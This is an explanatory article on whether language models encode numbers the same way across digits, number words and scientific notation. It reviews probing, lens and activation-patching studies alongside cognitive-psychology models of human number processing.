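# Format-independent number representations in language models: digits, number words and magnitude across layers

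## How a language model stores a number and how researchers read it

Writers can express the same quantity as "17", "seventeen" or "1.7 × 10¹", or in the digits of another script. People convert easily between these surface forms, or formats. The training text of a language model, the kind of neural network behind chat assistants, contains all of them. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study whether the model also forms an internal representation of the quantity that stays the same across formats. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines this field as the study of a model's internal computations in relation to its behaviour.

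The prompt "5 + 3 =" can be completed correctly with either "8" or "eight". In a language model these are two separate tokens, the fragments into which a program called the tokenizer cuts text. The model answers by assigning a probability to every token in a fixed list, called the vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) explains that the vocabulary maps each token to an integer ID, which the model uses to look up a vector in its embedding table. The ID doesn't mark "8" as a number or as the same number as "eight", so in the lookup, "8" is no closer to "eight" than to "pears". Any similarity between the vectors for "8" and "eight" comes from training.

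At the output, the digit and the number word are separate again, so a model can split its probability for one number between them. Suppose a model answers an addition problem with 55% on "8" and 40% on "eight" (invented figures). It gives that sum 95% in total, but a test that counts only "8" would record 55% and understate the model's confidence in the arithmetic.

### How tokenizers split numbers

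Tokenizers tend to keep common words whole, so "eight" is usually a single token. They split longer numbers, and model families differ on where. PaLM, the early Llama models and the Qwen models give every digit its own token, according to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), while newer Llama versions and OpenAI's open-weight models have a token for each number of one, two or three digits. *Benford's Curse* (2025) classifies Llama-2-7B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B as single-digit models, and Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B as multi-digit ones. In a few older models, such as BLOOM, the tokenizer's training data alone determines the boundaries, and a token may mix letters with digits.

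Models that group digits in threes also have to start from one end or the other:

| Scheme | "1234567" becomes | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| One token per digit | 1 · 2 · 3 · 4 · 5 · 6 · 7 | Qwen2.5, Gemma-2, Mistral-7B |
| Threes from the left | 123 · 456 · 7 | GPT-4, Llama-3.2 |
| Threes from the right | 1 · 234 · 567 | Arcee Trinity Large |

When digits are grouped from the left, the token "123" contributes 1,230,000 to 1234567 but 123,000 to 123456. Grouping from the right, which the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes, keeps each three-digit token at a fixed place value. In *Tokenization counts*, Singh and Strouse (2024) inserted commas into numbers to force right-hand grouping in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and arithmetic improved greatly. They also found that the models convert between the two groupings easily. So even a number written in plain digits can reach a model as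 more than one sequence of tokens.

Anthropic's Claude models supply several well-known examples in this field, but outsiders can only infer how they split numbers into tokens. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (2026) reports token counts for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Fable 5.1 as a number grows one digit at a time. The count rises at the first digit, the fourth, the seventh and so on up to the fortieth. This pattern fits grouping digits in threes from the left, but Anthropic documents the counts as estimates, and they do not show where the group boundaries fall.

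Number words take more tokens than digits. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (2025), a study of text embedding models, gives the example of 6789, which takes two or four tokens in digits and at least six when written as "six thousand seven hundred and eighty-nine".

Tokenization can spoil an experiment in two ways. First, Qwen2.5 keeps a space before digits as a separate token but merges a space into the word that follows it, as *Watermark Claims Under Test* also notes. After "5 + 3 =", a spaced digit answer therefore starts with a bare space and a spaced word answer starts with " eight", so comparing the scores of "8" and "eight" at that position compares the wrong tokens. Second, a measurement of a number's size may pick up its token count instead. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* (2026) reports that going from 9 to 10 adds a token in Gemma, Qwen, Mistral and Phi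 but not in Llama-3, so in the first four models larger numbers often have more tokens.

### The residual stream and the unembedding

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers. At each token position the model keeps a vector of $d$ numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. Its value at one layer and one position is a hidden state, $h_\ell$. In the notation of Barez and colleagues, without the normalisation steps, layer $\ell$ computes

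$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell).$$

The attention part (Attn) brings in information from other positions. The multilayer perceptron (MLP) then transforms each position separately. Both add their outputs to the hidden state, so a hidden state is the original token embedding plus everything the layers have added so far.

*PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that each position can attend only to itself and earlier positions. A number that spans several tokens therefore cannot be represented in full before its last token. If "17" is split into "1" and "7", no layer can store the number as 17 at the position of "1", because the text could still continue as 1, 17 or 1,700. If digits are grouped in threes from the left, the position of "123" likewise cannot reflect whether the token stands for thousands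 or millions.

After the last layer the unembedding, a matrix $W_U$ with one row $w_v$ for each token $v$, turns the hidden state into scores called logits. A function called softmax then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$\mathrm{logit}(v) = w_v \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}), \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}})),$$

where norm rescales the vector to a standard size. For the two answers to "5 + 3 =", assuming both are single tokens at the same position, this gives

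$$\log \frac{p(\text{8})}{p(\text{eight})} = (w_{\text{8}} - w_{\text{eight}}) \cdot \mathrm{norm}(h_{\text{final}}).$$

Anything in the final hidden state that raises both logits equally cancels out, so the choice between digit and word depends on a single direction in the space of hidden states. The hidden state can therefore represent "the answer is eight" in a way that doesn't affect that choice. The algebra shows only that such a representation is possible, and researchers have to measure a trained model to find out whether it has one.

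### Tools for reading a hidden state

The simplest instrument is the linear probe. Researchers collect hidden states from one layer for many numbers of known value and fit weights $w$ and a constant $b$ so that

$$\hat{y} = w \cdot h_\ell + b$$

comes as close as possible to the value, or to its logarithm. With several outputs and a softmax, the same recipe sorts numbers into classes, for instance by last digit. Accurate predictions on numbers left out of the fitting show that the layer holds the information in linear form. (A probe fitted on digits and tried on number words is a first test of format independence.)

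High probe accuracy can be misleading, though. A linear probe on a hidden state with 4,000 components has 4,000 weights to adjust, so with only a hundred numbers to fit, it can usually match any labels, even shuffled ones. Barez and colleagues recommend measuring selectivity, which Hewitt and Liang proposed in 2019. This is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus the accuracy of the same probe trained on random ones. It guards against a probe that memorises, but not against one that tracks a correlate of the value, such as the number of tokens. Even a sound probe may find information left over from earlier processing that no later layer uses.

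Lenses need no labels. They translate a hidden state into the model's own vocabulary and return a readout, a ranked list of tokens. The logit lens, which a blogger known as nostalgebraist introduced in 2020, applies the unembedding early:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(h_\ell)).$$

If the logit lens ranks "8" first at layer 20 of 32, the hidden state at that layer already points in the direction a final state would need to produce "8". The method works only to the extent that middle layers store a concept along the same direction as the last layer, and often they do not. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites earlier findings that the readouts are biased towards certain tokens, become unreliable in early layers, and fail altogether on some models, including BLOOM and OPT. A poor readout is therefore only weak evidence that a layer does not encode the number. Kongmanee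 (2025) likewise notes in *Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers in Language Models* that a probe may still recover an answer from a layer where the logit lens does badly.

The tuned lens tries to repair the mismatch by training a correction for each layer, a matrix $A_\ell$ and a vector $b_\ell$:

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U(A_\ell h_\ell + b_\ell)).$$

The tuned lens is trained to minimise the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another, between its output at each layer and the model's final output. This makes the readouts cleaner, but it also trains the lens to predict the final output whatever the layer is doing, and on multi-step problems the lens tends to miss the intermediate results.

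Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, built the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, on a different principle. Nudge the hidden state at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ slightly, and the final-layer states at that position and all later ones shift in response. For small nudges the response is linear, and a $d \times d$ matrix of partial derivatives, the Jacobian, describes it. On any one prompt this matrix mixes the model's general disposition to put a concept into words with whatever that prompt does with the concept. Averaging isolates the disposition:

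$$J_\ell = \operatorname*{average}_{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'} \; \partial h_{\text{final}}(t') \,/\, \partial h_\ell(t).$$

The average runs over starting positions $t$, over all positions $t'$ from there on, and over 1,000 prompts that resemble pretraining text. The readout is then

$$\mathrm{softmax}(W_U\,\mathrm{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)).$$

Setting $J_\ell$ to the identity matrix turns the J-lens into the logit lens, and the two are identical at the last layer. The J-lens gives high ranks to words that a hidden state would, on average across contexts, make the model more likely to produce now or later. Researchers who work on open models can sometimes use published matrices. *Silent Dissent* (2026) uses those on the Neuronpedia website for Qwen and Llama, but it fits a new lens for the instruction-tuned Gemma model because the published one came from the base model.

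The J-lens also has limits in the early and late layers. Gurnee and colleagues describe its readouts as noisy and largely uninterpretable in roughly the first third of the layers. In the last few layers, the readouts shift to the predicted next token. Barez and colleagues put the useful range in Claude Sonnet 4.5 at about 38% to 92% of the way through the model.

Like the other two lenses, the basic J-lens can also only show concepts that fit in one token, which is a serious restriction for numbers. Llama-3 has single tokens for two-digit numbers, so seventeen can appear in a readout as "17". A model that splits numbers into single digits has no such token, so a "1" near the top of the list could stand for 1 or for the first digit of 17 or 100. Comparisons of digits and number words through a lens therefore partly reflect which of them have their own tokens in the model's vocabulary.

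### Tools for changing a hidden state

Only interventions can show that a model uses the information that probes and lenses read from it. This limit applies to the J-lens too, because its derivatives measure effects averaged over other prompts. Its readout on "5 + 3 =" therefore does not establish that the listed tokens contributed to the model's computation of that particular sum.

Activation patching tests this directly. Run the model on a source prompt, "5 + 3 =", and store a hidden state. Then run it on a target prompt, "5 + 4 =", and run the target once more with the stored state in place of the target's own at the same layer and position. If the output moves from "9" towards "8", that state was enough, in this context, to carry the difference between the sums. Barez and colleagues write the effect as

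$$s_S(x) = M(f(x)) - M(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})),$$

where $f$ is the model, $x$ the target prompt, $S$ the place of the patch, $\tilde h_S$ the stored state, and $M$ a score such as the logit of "9" minus the logit of "8". Layer and position matter a great deal. A patch at the position of the second addend before the first layer merely rewrites the question. A patch at "=" in a late layer may transplant an answer that is already complete. Researchers therefore sweep over many layers and positions and look for where the effect appears.

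Lincroft and colleagues showed that the logit lens readout of a state can differ greatly from the state's effect on the model's answer. In a prompt about the Eiffel Tower, the logit lens ranked "France" first and "Paris" third for the layer-20 state at "Tower". When they patched that state into a prompt about the city where the Colosseum stands, the answer changed from "Rome" to "Paris".

A whole hidden state carries much besides the number, so finer versions replace only part of it. If $w$ is a probe's direction, scaled to length one, then

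$$\tilde h = h_{\text{target}} + \big[(h_{\text{source}} - h_{\text{target}}) \cdot w\big]\,w$$

moves over only the component that the probe reads and leaves the rest alone. Gurnee and colleagues do something similar with the J-lens: they measure a hidden state along the lens directions of two tokens, exchange the two values, and write the result back. Another variant, amnesic probing, deletes the component. When deletion damages the answers, the information was in use. When nothing happens, the case stays open, because the model may hold a second copy elsewhere or reach the answer by another route.

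Steering adds a vector instead of copying one:

$$\tilde h_\ell = h_\ell + \alpha v.$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the strength of the intervention, and $v$ may be a probe's weights or the difference between two averages, such as the mean hidden state over large numbers minus the mean over small ones. If the answers change steadily as $\alpha$ grows, that is evidence that the direction has causal influence. It is weaker evidence about what the direction represents, since the intervention can affect several features at once, and a vector computed from one set of prompts may fail on another. For example, a "size" vector computed from digits in Qwen could change the number's magnitude, its length in tokens, or both, and a larger answer would be consistent with any of these.

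## What it means for a number representation to be independent of format

*Numeracy for Language Models* (Spithourakis and Riedel, 2018) distinguishes a number, a mathematical object with a magnitude, from a numeral, a symbol for it such as "17" or "seventeen". A representation is format-independent if the same value has the same representation, with the same effects, whichever numeral the text contains. A model can satisfy one part of this definition but not another, so two researchers who both report a "shared" number code may have found different things. Cognitive psychologists faced the same ambiguity when they studied how people represent numbers.

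### Three models of human number processing

McCloskey, Caramazza and Basili (1985), in *Cognitive Mechanisms in Number Processing and Calculation*, set out a model of how people understand numerals and calculate, in which all number processing goes through a single abstract code. McCloskey (1992), in *Cognitive mechanisms in numerical processing*, gives the example of 5030, which a reader converts into {5}10EXP3, {3}10EXP1, meaning five thousands and three tens. Arithmetic uses only this code, and separate processes turn the result back into digits or words. The model therefore predicts that people whose brain damage impairs arithmetic but spares reading and writing numbers will make the same errors in every format.

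McCloskey and his colleagues tested this on PS, a financial planner who had had a stroke. They gave her multiplication problems in digits, written words or dots, and asked for answers in each of the three forms. Her error rate was 12% for digits, 13% for words and 13% for dots, and she tended to fail on the same problems across formats (the correlations between formats ran from 0.83 to 0.90). McCloskey suggests that PS used one code for all formats, but cautions that she might have turned every problem into the sound of the words and looked up the answer in that form. Her typical mistakes were right answers to a problem with a nearby number, such as 48 (6 × 8) for 7 × 8, which he takes as tentative support for a code that represents quantities.

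Stanislas Dehaene's triple-code model, from 1992, has separate codes for digits, number words and analogue magnitude. The magnitude code resembles a number line. Dehaene (2002) describes each number on it as a spread of activation that overlaps most with those of its neighbours. In this model, comparing two numbers uses the magnitude code, so comparisons should show the same pattern in any format, but damage to the digit code or the word code could disrupt some exact tasks and spare others. People do take longer to pick the larger of 7 and 6 than of 7 and 2, and McCloskey cites experiments that found this effect with digits, number words, dot patterns and Japanese numerals.

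Campbell and Clark (1988), in *An Encoding-Complex View of Cognitive Number Processing*, proposed an account without the abstract code. In their view, a numeral activates many specific codes (visual, phonological, articulatory and others), which then activate one another. Arithmetic can therefore work differently for digits and for words, and a digit's appearance can affect tasks where appearance is irrelevant. They reanalysed the errors of HY, a brain-damaged man who had read about 5,000 numbers aloud. His wrong answers tended to be close in value to the right ones, to have the same parity, and to correspond to similar-looking digits.

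Campbell and Clark also pointed out that HY could match number words to digits but had trouble comparing the sizes of number words. McCloskey replied that the two tests took place months apart, and that HY scored 95% on the comparison task once he had improved. McCloskey also complained that Campbell and Clark's theory never specifies which codes people use for which tasks, and so makes no clear predictions.

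If McCloskey's theory applies to language models, we would expect a model to use one representation for every task once it has processed the numeral. If Dehaene's applies, we would expect a common code for size and separate codes for digits and words. If Campbell and Clark's applies, we would expect the format to keep affecting both the representation and the answers.

### One probe for both formats

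Suppose a toy model has hidden states with two components and stores a value $v$ as $(v, 0)$ when the number is in digits and as $(0, v)$ when it is in words, so "7" is $(7, 0)$ and "seven" is $(0, 7)$. Whether this model has a format-independent representation depends on which of four claims we test.

The weakest claim is that a single linear probe can recover the value from both formats. Write $h_D(v)$ and $h_W(v)$ for the hidden states of $v$ in digits and in words. Researchers fit one set of weights on a mixture of the two, looking for $w$ and $b$ such that

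$$w \cdot h_D(v) + b \approx v \quad\text{and}\quad w \cdot h_W(v) + b \approx v,$$

and then test the probe on values that they left out of the fitting in both formats.

The toy model passes perfectly because the probe $(1, 1)$ adds the two components, one of which is always zero, and gets $v$ every time. But the researcher's probe does the adding, and the model itself may never combine the two components. A real hidden state gives a probe far more ways to combine two unrelated codes like this. Success on a mixture of formats therefore shows little more than that the value is available in each format.

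Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) found a result of this kind for parity in *The Representational Geometry of Number*. They studied Qwen2.5-Math, a version of Qwen2.5 with extra training on mathematical text, and plotted its states for the numbers 1 to 9 along the direction between the average state for odd numbers and the average state for even ones. This one direction separated odd from even numbers in both digits and words, although the same nine numbers had been used to define it.

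### A probe that transfers from one format to the other

A harder test is to fit the probe on digits alone and apply it unchanged to number words. In the toy model, the digit probe is $(1, 0)$, which returns zero for every number word. The toy model therefore fails this test even though it passed the previous one, so a paper that reports only a jointly trained probe has not shown transfer from digits to words.

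Reporting a probe's correlation but not the size of its errors can make a shifted or stretched code look identical to the original. For example, if words were stored as $(v + 5, 0)$, the digit probe would be off by five every time, but its output would correlate perfectly with the true values.

A probe may transfer from one format to another but not in the other direction. Suppose a model represents a number $v$ as $(v, v)$ when it is written in digits and as $(v, 0)$ when it is written in words. The smallest probe weights that fit the digits are $(\tfrac12, \tfrac12)$, which give half the right value for every word. The smallest weights that fit the words are $(1, 0)$, which also give the right value for digits. Failure in one direction therefore doesn't rule out a shared component, so researchers need to test both. They have applied this kind of test to decimal and scientific notation as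 well as to words.

Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, tested transfer from digits to words in Llama 3 8B. Their probes recover a number one decimal digit at a time. On unseen numbers written in digits, the probes got the whole number right about 91% of the time, averaged over all but the earliest layers. On the words "zero" to "fifty", the same probes' accuracy varied by layer and peaked at 68.6% at layer 14, still far higher than the toy model would achieve. The real gap between digits and words is probably larger than these two percentages suggest, because the 68.6% comes from the best layer, picked after the fact on a set of only 51 numbers.

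Part of this transfer could come from the embeddings. "5" and "five" occur in similar contexts, so a model tends to learn similar vectors for them, and that similarity can persist in the residual stream into the middle layers. A probe at layer 14 might then succeed on "five" even if no layer had computed its value. The easiest control is to run the same transfer test on the raw embeddings and measure how much the later layers improve on that result.

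A better control uses number words that span several tokens, because no single embedding contains the value of "four hundred and twelve". Levy and Geva's set allows a rough version of this. Of its 51 numbers, 24 are simple words, such as "seven" or "thirty", and 27 are compounds, such as "twenty-two". If the 68.6% counts whole numbers, as their main results do, then the probes got 35 right, and at least 11 of those were compounds. To get "twenty-two" right, the state at the end of the phrase has to contain both digits, and the embedding of "two" can't supply both. I think this makes it unlikely that similar embeddings explain the whole result, though I'd like to see the two groups scored separately.

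McCloskey's caveat about PS also applies here. A model might convert "twenty-two" into whatever it uses for "22", just as PS might have converted digits into spoken words. The digit probe would then transfer even though the common code belonged to one of the formats. Levy and Geva's result is compatible with such a conversion, because their probes decode decimal digits and English number words are also built on tens.

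### The same geometry

Hidden states can also match in their arrangement. If the distances between 1, 2, 3 and so on are the same in both formats, then some rotation, together with a shift and a change of scale, maps the digit states onto the word states. Procrustes analysis, a standard method for comparing shapes, finds the best such map. Let $X$ be a matrix with one row for each number in digits, and $Y$ the same for words. The method computes

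$$M^2 = \min_{s, R, t} \lVert sXR + \mathbf{1}t^\top - Y \rVert_F^2,$$

where $s$ is the scale, $R$ the rotation (reflections count too), $t$ the shift, and $M^2$ the mismatch that remains. In the toy model a quarter turn takes $(v, 0)$ to $(0, v)$, so $M^2$ is zero.

The toy model thus has identical geometry in both formats, even though its digit probe fails on words. Even a linear probe trained on both formats can fail when the geometry matches. If words were stored as $(-v, 0)$, a half turn would map them onto the digits, but any linear probe whose output rises with $v$ on digits would fall with $v$ on words. The table compares three ways of storing words, with digits stored as $(v, 0)$ throughout.

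| Words stored as | One probe for both | Digit probe (1, 0) on words | Map from digits to words |
|---|---|---|---|
| (v, 1) | (1, 0) | reads v | shift only |
| (0, v) | (1, 1) | reads 0 | quarter turn |
| (−v, 0) | none exists | reads −v | half turn |

All three have the same geometry, but only the first has a common direction for value, with the format in a separate component. "The same up to a rotation" is therefore a much weaker claim than "the same up to a shift". Procrustes analysis gives the researcher a rotation matrix, but it doesn't show that any layer of the model applies that rotation. The model could have learned two ordered lists of numbers separately, with no connection between them.

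As with probes, small sets of numbers make this test easy to pass. In a space with thousands of dimensions, nine hidden states could all be equally far from one another. A rotation could then match them to nine other equidistant states in any order, taking 5 to "eight" as easily as to "five". Researchers therefore have to compare $M^2$ with its value after shuffling the labels, and should ideally fit the rotation on some numbers and test it on others.

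Hu and colleagues used the shuffled comparison on representations of the numbers 1 to 9, taken from a layer three quarters of the way through each model. The numbers appeared in sentences for different tasks, such as "I have a total of 3 apples" for quantity. The average mismatch between tasks was about 0.010, compared with 0.077 to 0.273 when the labels were shuffled. Most of the numbers were written as digits, so these results don't measure the mismatch between digits and words.

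The evidence on formats comes from plots of the models' representations. In BERT, an older language model, digits and number words occupy separate regions, and the numbers run in a similar order within each. Hu and colleagues see this as evidence against the Platonic representation hypothesis, according to which large networks converge towards one ideal representation. In Qwen2.5-Math, the two layouts are nearly parallel. If they were parallel in the full space, a shift would map one onto the other, and the digit probe would transfer to number words with a constant error. But the plot shows only two dimensions, which capture a limited part of the variation, and the layouts could be at right angles in the other dimensions. Researchers have also looked for a rotation between the representations of numbers in text and in images.

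Hu and colleagues' comparison of tasks shows a pattern similar to the toy model's in a real model, Qwen2.5-Math. The main directions of variation for one task usually explained less than 20% of the variation in another, but after the best linear mapping, the correlations between tasks were typically 0.80 to 0.90. The corresponding figures for digits and words in the toy model are 0% and 1. With nine numbers and five sentences per task, such correlations are high partly by chance, so I put more weight on the low overlap.

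### The same effects on later computation

The last claim is about use. Run the prompt "4 + 3 =", and at the position of "4" patch in the hidden state of "seven" from the prompt "seven + 3 =". If later layers treat the value alike whatever its format, the answer should change from 7 to 10, just as it would with the state of "7" from "7 + 3 =". For a model $f$, a target prompt $x$ and a place $S$, the claim is that

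$$f(x_{[S \leftarrow h_W(v)]}) \approx f(x_{[S \leftarrow h_D(v)]}).$$

A failed patch from words is evidence about format only at layers where the patch from digits to digits works. At other layers, the patch may fail for a different reason, for instance because the model has already moved the number to another position. The result should also hold for several tasks, since a state that works in a sum might fail in a comparison. Levy and Geva changed the model's answers by editing hidden states, but the numbers they edited were written in digits, so their experiment shows causal influence within a single format.

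Patching the whole hidden state also copies information about the format. The model might then answer "ten" instead of "10". A more serious problem is that later layers could use this information to process numbers written as words separately. The patch would then give the right answer even though the two formats share no encoding of the number's value. Patching "seven" into a prompt that already contains "7" is a useful check. The value stays the same, so any change in the output must come from something else in the state, most likely the format.

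Researchers can also transfer just the difference between two values:

$$\tilde h = h_D(4) + h_W(7) - h_W(4).$$

Adding the state for "seven" to the state for the digit 4 and subtracting the state for "four" cancels anything that all number words have in common. If digits are $(v, 0)$ and words are $(v, 1)$, the result is $(4, 0) + (7, 1) - (4, 1) = (7, 0)$, which is the digit state for 7. In the original toy model, where words are $(0, v)$, the result is $(4, 0) + (0, 7) - (0, 4) = (4, 3)$, which is not the state of any number in either format.

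Number words that span several tokens complicate both kinds of patch. If researchers replace the state at the last token of "twenty-two", later layers can still attend to the original state at "twenty". Single-token words avoid this problem, but their embeddings are the most likely to be close to those of the digits.

Even with a clean patch, two formats can have the same effects without having the same representation. For example, if a later layer of the toy model adds the two components, it gets 7 from $(4, 3)$ and answers the sum correctly, while the digit probe still outputs 4. Full format independence therefore requires that, at the same layer and position, a probe trained on one format works on the other and a value patched from one format into the other has its usual effects.

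## Magnitude: whether one reading of size works across notations

Size is the most natural candidate for a format-independent number code, because 570 and 5.7 × 10² have the same size however different they look. A magnitude code is a direction $u$ in the hidden state along which numbers lie in order of size:

$$h(n) \approx h_0 + g(n)\,u + \text{everything else}.$$

Here $g$ is any function that increases with $n$. If $g(n) = n$, the spacing is linear, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 1,001 and 1,002. If $g(n) = \log n$, pairs with the same ratio are equally far apart, so 1 and 2 are as far apart as 1,000 and 2,000.

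Researchers usually fit magnitude probes to the logarithm of the number, mainly because regression minimises squared errors, and the largest numbers would dominate a fit to raw values from ten to ten billion. On a base-2 logarithmic scale, an error of 0.1 corresponds to about 7% for any number.

The logarithm also makes crude probes look good, though. In a set with equally many numbers of each length from 2 to 10 digits, spread evenly within each length, the number of digits alone predicts the logarithm with an R² (the share of the variance explained) of about 0.99, even though the typical guess at the number itself would be off by more than 50%. A high R² on such a set therefore doesn't show that a probe reads more than the number of digits.

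### Reading numbers from addition problems

In *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024) gave Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B 1,000 addition questions for each length from 2 to 10 digits. At every layer, they trained linear probes to predict the base-2 logarithm of each addend from the hidden state at its last digit, and that of the model's own answer from the hidden state at the end of the prompt.

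R² was high at every layer, but in the first layer of Llama-2-7B the probe gave nearly the same prediction for all numbers of the same length. By layer 10 the predictions were close to the true values, and by layer 30 they were noisier again. Zhu and colleagues also trained probes to predict a random number with as many digits as the addends, a task a probe could do only by using length. These probes did clearly worse than probes for the real addends, so the hidden states hold more than the digit count.

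The readings were still imprecise. At every layer, fewer than half fell within 1% of the true number, and probes with an extra nonlinear layer did no better. The models may represent numbers more precisely in another code, since *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes built on periodic features decode numbers more accurately than probes of this type, and Levy and Geva attribute the models' numerical errors to digit-wise codes.

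A patching experiment on Mistral-7B suggests that the model doesn't use the magnitude recovered by the probe when it adds. The probe recovers the value of a whole number from the state at its last digit. Zhu and colleagues replaced the layer-8 state at the last digit of 5678 with the matching state from 9999. If later layers took the addend's size from this position, the model would have answered 5678 + 1234 with 11,233. It answered 6,913 instead, as if only the 8 had changed to a 9. Patching the first digit likewise had the effect of changing 5678 to 9678. At least for exact addition, the model took one digit from each position.

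Zhu and colleagues had more success with the model's answer. They added a vector along the answer's probe direction to six consecutive layers while the model was writing. With layers 14 to 19, the output became a larger number in 73% of 1,000 problems, far more often than in a baseline without this direction. For 2936 + 3519, for example, the model wrote 12515 instead of 6455. The direction therefore influences the output, but they counted any larger number as a success and didn't test whether the answer grows in proportion to the vector, as it should if the direction is a scale of size.

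### Whether the spacing is logarithmic

In the title of Zhu and colleagues' paper, "linearly" means that a linear probe can recover the value. The probes were fitted to logarithms, so the results don't show that numbers are evenly spaced, though later papers often cite the paper as evidence that they are. The results don't show that the spacing is logarithmic either. Fitting a probe with thousands of weights can pick out whichever direction best matches the target, so the choice of target affects the spacing found.

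AlQuabeh, Bojkovic and colleagues (2025), in *Number Representations in LLMs*, used principal component analysis, which finds the direction along which hidden states vary most without using the numbers' values. They averaged the positions along this direction of numbers close to 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and fitted a factor β by which the gap between neighbouring groups grows. Logarithmic spacing gives β = 1, linear spacing gives β = 10, and values below 1 mean stronger compression than a logarithm.

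AlQuabeh and colleagues found β between 0.54 and 0.83 in Pythia-2.8B, GPT-2 Large and Llama-2-7B, 1.05 in Mistral-7B, and 1.14 and 1.33 in two newer Llama models. Even 1.33 is heavy compression, equivalent to positions that grow as $n^{0.12}$. The 1.14 came from Llama-3.1-8B and means little, because the numbers in that model were barely in order along the direction used for these estimates (rank correlation 0.41). When they used a supervised method that targeted the raw numbers, β rose in every model, to between 1.15 and 14.9. The measured compression therefore depends partly on which direction the researcher picks.

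To control for length, they replaced the numbers with random letter strings of about as many tokens. In GPT-2 Large, the strings were not ordered by length along the main direction (0.11), but in Pythia and Mistral they were almost as well ordered as the numbers (0.89 in both). The main direction accounted for less of the variation in the letter strings than in the numbers, so the numbers have additional structure. Still, some of the apparent number line in Pythia and Mistral could be a scale of length.

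Cacioli (2026), in *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations*, separated size from length more directly. He put 26 numbers from 1 to 1,000 into five sentences and measured the distances between all 325 pairs of hidden states. In Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B, differences between logarithms matched these distances better than plain differences at all 16 layers in the upper half of the model. At the best layers in Llama, log differences explained 83–88% of the variance in distance, and plain differences explained 14–32%. When both log size and digit count were used to explain the distances, log size accounted for 55–63% of the variance and digit count for 8–15%. Token count can't explain the result in Llama-3, because the model has a single token for 25 of the 26 numbers.

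Cacioli suggests that the spacing comes from the training text, where small numbers are far more common than large ones. In half a million web documents, he found that the frequency of a number $n$ falls roughly as $n^{-0.77}$. Theories of efficient coding predict near-logarithmic codes for such a distribution, because a code is more efficient when it distinguishes common values more finely. The evidence is a correlation, since Cacioli did not train a model on text with a different distribution.

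### Distance, size and ratio effects

People are slower to choose between two numbers when they are close, such as 7 and 6, which is called the distance effect. A compressed number line also predicts a size effect, in which 2 and 3 are easier to tell apart than 8 and 9. If the spacing is exactly logarithmic, both effects follow from a ratio effect, in which difficulty depends only on the ratio of the two numbers. *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* credits Shah and colleagues (2023) with finding all three effects in language models' number representations.

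Cacioli tested for the ratio effect in behaviour with questions that mix wordings, such as whether "three dozen" or "twenty-eight" is more. Llama's accuracy rose from 75% when the larger number exceeded the smaller by 5% to 89% when it was three times as large. Qwen2.5-7B also showed a ratio effect. In Mistral, the absolute difference predicted accuracy better, although its hidden states were just as logarithmic as Llama's. Mistral also scored 50% on comparisons of plain digits, because it kept choosing by position. Cacioli's *Categorical Perception in Large Language Model Hidden States* reports at least 99.9% for Mistral on the same kind of comparison. The prompt evidently matters a lot, so such failures are weak evidence about how the model represents numbers.

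Cacioli pushed hidden states along a magnitude direction. At layer 5 of Llama, this changed the model's answers four times as much as pushes in random directions did, but the shift was under three percentage points. At layer 23, where the logarithmic pattern was clearest, pushing along the magnitude direction had little more effect than random pushes. He fitted the direction to only 26 numbers, so it may not be the one the model uses.

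Lengths of time also had logarithmic spacing, but "120 seconds" was closer to other numbers of seconds than to "2 minutes". Llama and Mistral performed at chance when comparing durations in mixed units. These results show that logarithmic spacing within one way of writing doesn't imply a common scale across several, though they aren't strictly a failure of format independence, because 120 and 2 are different numbers. All the evidence on the spacing of numbers so far comes from digits, so we don't yet know whether a second notation uses the same scale.

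### Decimal and scientific notation

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) ran the fullest test of a second notation in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*. They wrote 11,200 questions of the form "Which is larger, 5.7 × 10² or 580?", each with one number in scientific notation and one in ordinary decimal notation. The numbers had 2 to 9 digits before conversion. In seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, they fitted linear probes at the last token of each number to predict its base-2 logarithm.

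In Mistral-7B, one probe trained on both notations reached an R² above 0.998 on new questions, with a median error of about 2.3%. Digit length alone would leave a typical error of over 50%, so the probe uses much more than length. Yuchi and colleagues caution that this precision is possible only because the probe has adapted to one specific prompt. On numbers from scientific papers, a probe for Mistral reached an R² of 0.51 and a median error of 19%. Yuchi and colleagues suggest that numbers in papers play many roles, which the model may represent in different parts of the hidden state.

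Transfer between notations was much worse. A probe trained only on decimals scored an R² of 0.56 on scientific notation, and one trained only on scientific notation scored 0.34 on decimals. If these are ordinary R² values, the root-mean-square error is a factor of roughly 30 for the decimal probe and roughly 70 for the other. If they are squared correlations, they ignore any constant shift or stretch in the predictions, so the actual errors could be larger. Counting the digits would score far higher in both cases.

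These results support the weakest of the four claims that make up format independence, that one probe can read both notations. They count against the second, that a probe trained on one notation works unchanged on the other. Yuchi and colleagues didn't compare the geometry of the two notations or patch a value from one into the other, so they didn't test the last two claims.

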